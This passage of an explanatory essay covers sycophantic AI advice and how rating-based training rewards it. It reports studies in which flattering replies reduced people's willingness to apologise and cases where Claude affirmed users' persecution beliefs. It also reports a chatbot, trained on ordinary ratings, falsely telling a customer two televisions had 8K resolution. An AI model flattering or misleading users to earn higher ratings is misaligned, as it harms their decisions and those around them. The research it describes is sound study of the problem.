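Repairing the conflict meant apologising, taking the initiative to improve things or changing one's own behaviour. For the real conflicts, people's willingness to do this fell by about 10%, and their belief that they were right rose by about 25%. In letters to the other person, 75% of participants who had received critical advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received sycophantic advice.

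The effect on people's judgement seems to have come from the content of the advice rather than its tone. The first experiment tested each reply in a warm, informal style and in a neutral, machine-like one, and the tone made no significant difference to whether people felt they were right or wanted to make amends. Warmth training can make a model less accurate, but removing the warmth from sycophantic advice apparently doesn't make it less misleading. People trusted the advice less when they were told it came from an AI than when they believed a person had written it, but it influenced them just as much.

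These experiments are good evidence that people can prefer advice that makes them less inclined to correct their own mistakes. There was no neutral condition, so the experiments don't show how much of the difference comes from flattery doing harm and how much from criticism doing good. Cheng and colleagues found that people often interpreted attempts at neutral replies as approval. The experiments also measured people's intentions straight after the advice, not whether they later apologised or saved a friendship. Some participants in the third experiment may have been in the right, and for them, being less willing to apologise was not necessarily a loss.

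Anthropic has found a similar pattern in actual use. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that it might be weakening people's control over their own judgements and choices. In some, Claude emphatically confirmed a user's belief that others were persecuting them, passed definitive moral judgement on someone it knew of only from the user, or wrote a complete personal message that the user appeared to send unchanged.

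Severe cases occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but they were considerably more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. Users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for harm. The researchers judged that potential from the text and did not follow up with users, so some of them may have been fine. But training a model on those ratings without correction would reward the conversations that the researchers found most worrying.

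### Asking for the rating later

One remedy is to ask people for feedback after they have seen the results of following the advice. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that ordinary feedback rewards an assistant for raising users' expectations. When someone rates shopping advice before the product arrives, the rating depends on how good they expect the product to be, and the assistant can raise that expectation by exaggerating.

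The researchers studied this with chatbots that recommended products, restaurants or online courses. Each customer chose between three options and had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot could see the full list of features, but the customer had to ask about them. The researchers scored the customer's benefit, U, as follows:

- U = 0 if the customer chose nothing.
- U = −1 if the customer chose an option that did not meet the requirement.
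- U = (lowest price of a suitable option) / (price paid) if the chosen option was suitable.

If the cheapest 8K television costs $1,000 and the customer buys a different one for $1,250, the benefit is 0.8. If none of the three televisions has 8K resolution, the best a truthful chatbot can do is say so, which leaves the customer with a benefit of 0 instead of −1.

Waiting for real people to live with real purchases would be slow, and deliberately giving some of them bad advice would be unethical. The method therefore simulates the consequences, and RLHS stands for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. It adds a step between the conversation and the rating:

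1. A customer talks to the chatbot and decides what to buy, if anything.
2. Another language model simulates what happens next, for example that the customer unpacks the television and finds that it doesn't have 8K resolution.
3. The customer compares two such experiences, each with its outcome, and says which was better.
4. The developer uses these choices for ordinary preference tuning, with either reinforcement learning or DPO.

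In the main experiments, a language model also played the customer. The researchers trained some chatbots with hindsight feedback and others with ordinary feedback given at the end of the conversation, using models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. With ordinary feedback in the shopping test, customers' satisfaction rose steadily while their benefit fell below zero, so on average they would have done better to buy nothing. One chatbot trained with ordinary feedback told a customer that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. With hindsight feedback, satisfaction and benefit both rose, and the corresponding chatbot truthfully said that none of the options was suitable.

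Liang and colleagues also used TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, to evaluate models trained only on the shopping task. Hindsight feedback led to better scores than ordinary feedback, which left the model less truthful than before training. In their online study, real people benefited more from the chatbot trained with hindsight and were more satisfied with it.

This is encouraging because it suggests that preference tuning can reward answers that benefit people, if those people know enough when they judge the answers. But the shopping task is unusually easy. Each customer had one clear requirement, the list of features showed whether a product met it, and the purchase had no other consequences. A simulation of what happens after someone leaves their job or confronts a relative would be much less reliable.

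The researchers argue that the simulation doesn't have to be perfect, because its errors don't depend on what the chatbot said, so the chatbot gains nothing by misleading the customer about the outcome. That removes one incentive to deceive, but a chatbot can still earn more reward by sending people to a restaurant that the simulation consistently overrates.

Using real outcomes would avoid this problem, but the developer would have to wait for them. A shopper may know within days whether a purchase was suitable, but a student needs a term to find out whether a course was worthwhile, and by then the developer may have replaced the model. A long wait also gives other things time to affect the result, so a user may blame the assistant for bad luck. Some users may not reply at all after so long.

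Delayed feedback is also harder to turn into comparisons. A rater can read two answers side by side, but a user who follows one piece of advice never finds out how the other would have worked. The developer would have to simulate the missing outcome or compare large groups of people who received different advice. Group comparisons require many more users for each conclusion and provide little evidence about which sentence in an answer made the difference.

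### Benefits that a later rating would miss

Waiting longer would not reveal every consequence. A customer who pays $1,250 for a suitable television may be delighted with it and never learn that another suitable one cost $1,000. Liang and colleagues allow for this by testing two versions of their method, one in which the customer gets only limited information about the outcome, as real customers usually do, and another in which the customer learns everything relevant.

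Prevented harm is just as hard to notice. If an assistant persuades someone to install a smoke alarm and there is never a fire, the advice may look like a waste of money. If it persuades someone to see a doctor about a mole that turns out to be harmless, the visit may later seem unnecessary, even though it was sensible. Rating advice by its outcome penalises good advice that was unlucky and rewards bad advice that happened to work.

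Sycophantic advice may also change how users judge it. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, it made people surer that they had been right. If a user gets such advice about a quarrel with a friend and the friendship later ends, they may blame the friend and still think well of the assistant. Asking them again after a year wouldn't necessarily correct the first rating, because the advice has influenced their judgement. The friend, who missed out on an apology, isn't asked for a rating.

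A student whose assistant writes every essay may finish the year satisfied and with good marks, without knowing how much better they would write if they had practised. Researchers could measure the difference by testing the student without the assistant and giving the same test to similar students who had worked without it. To judge advice about a quarrel, they could ask the other person involved. People can't tell whether health advice kept them from falling ill, so researchers would have to assign the advice at random and compare how many people fall ill with and without it.
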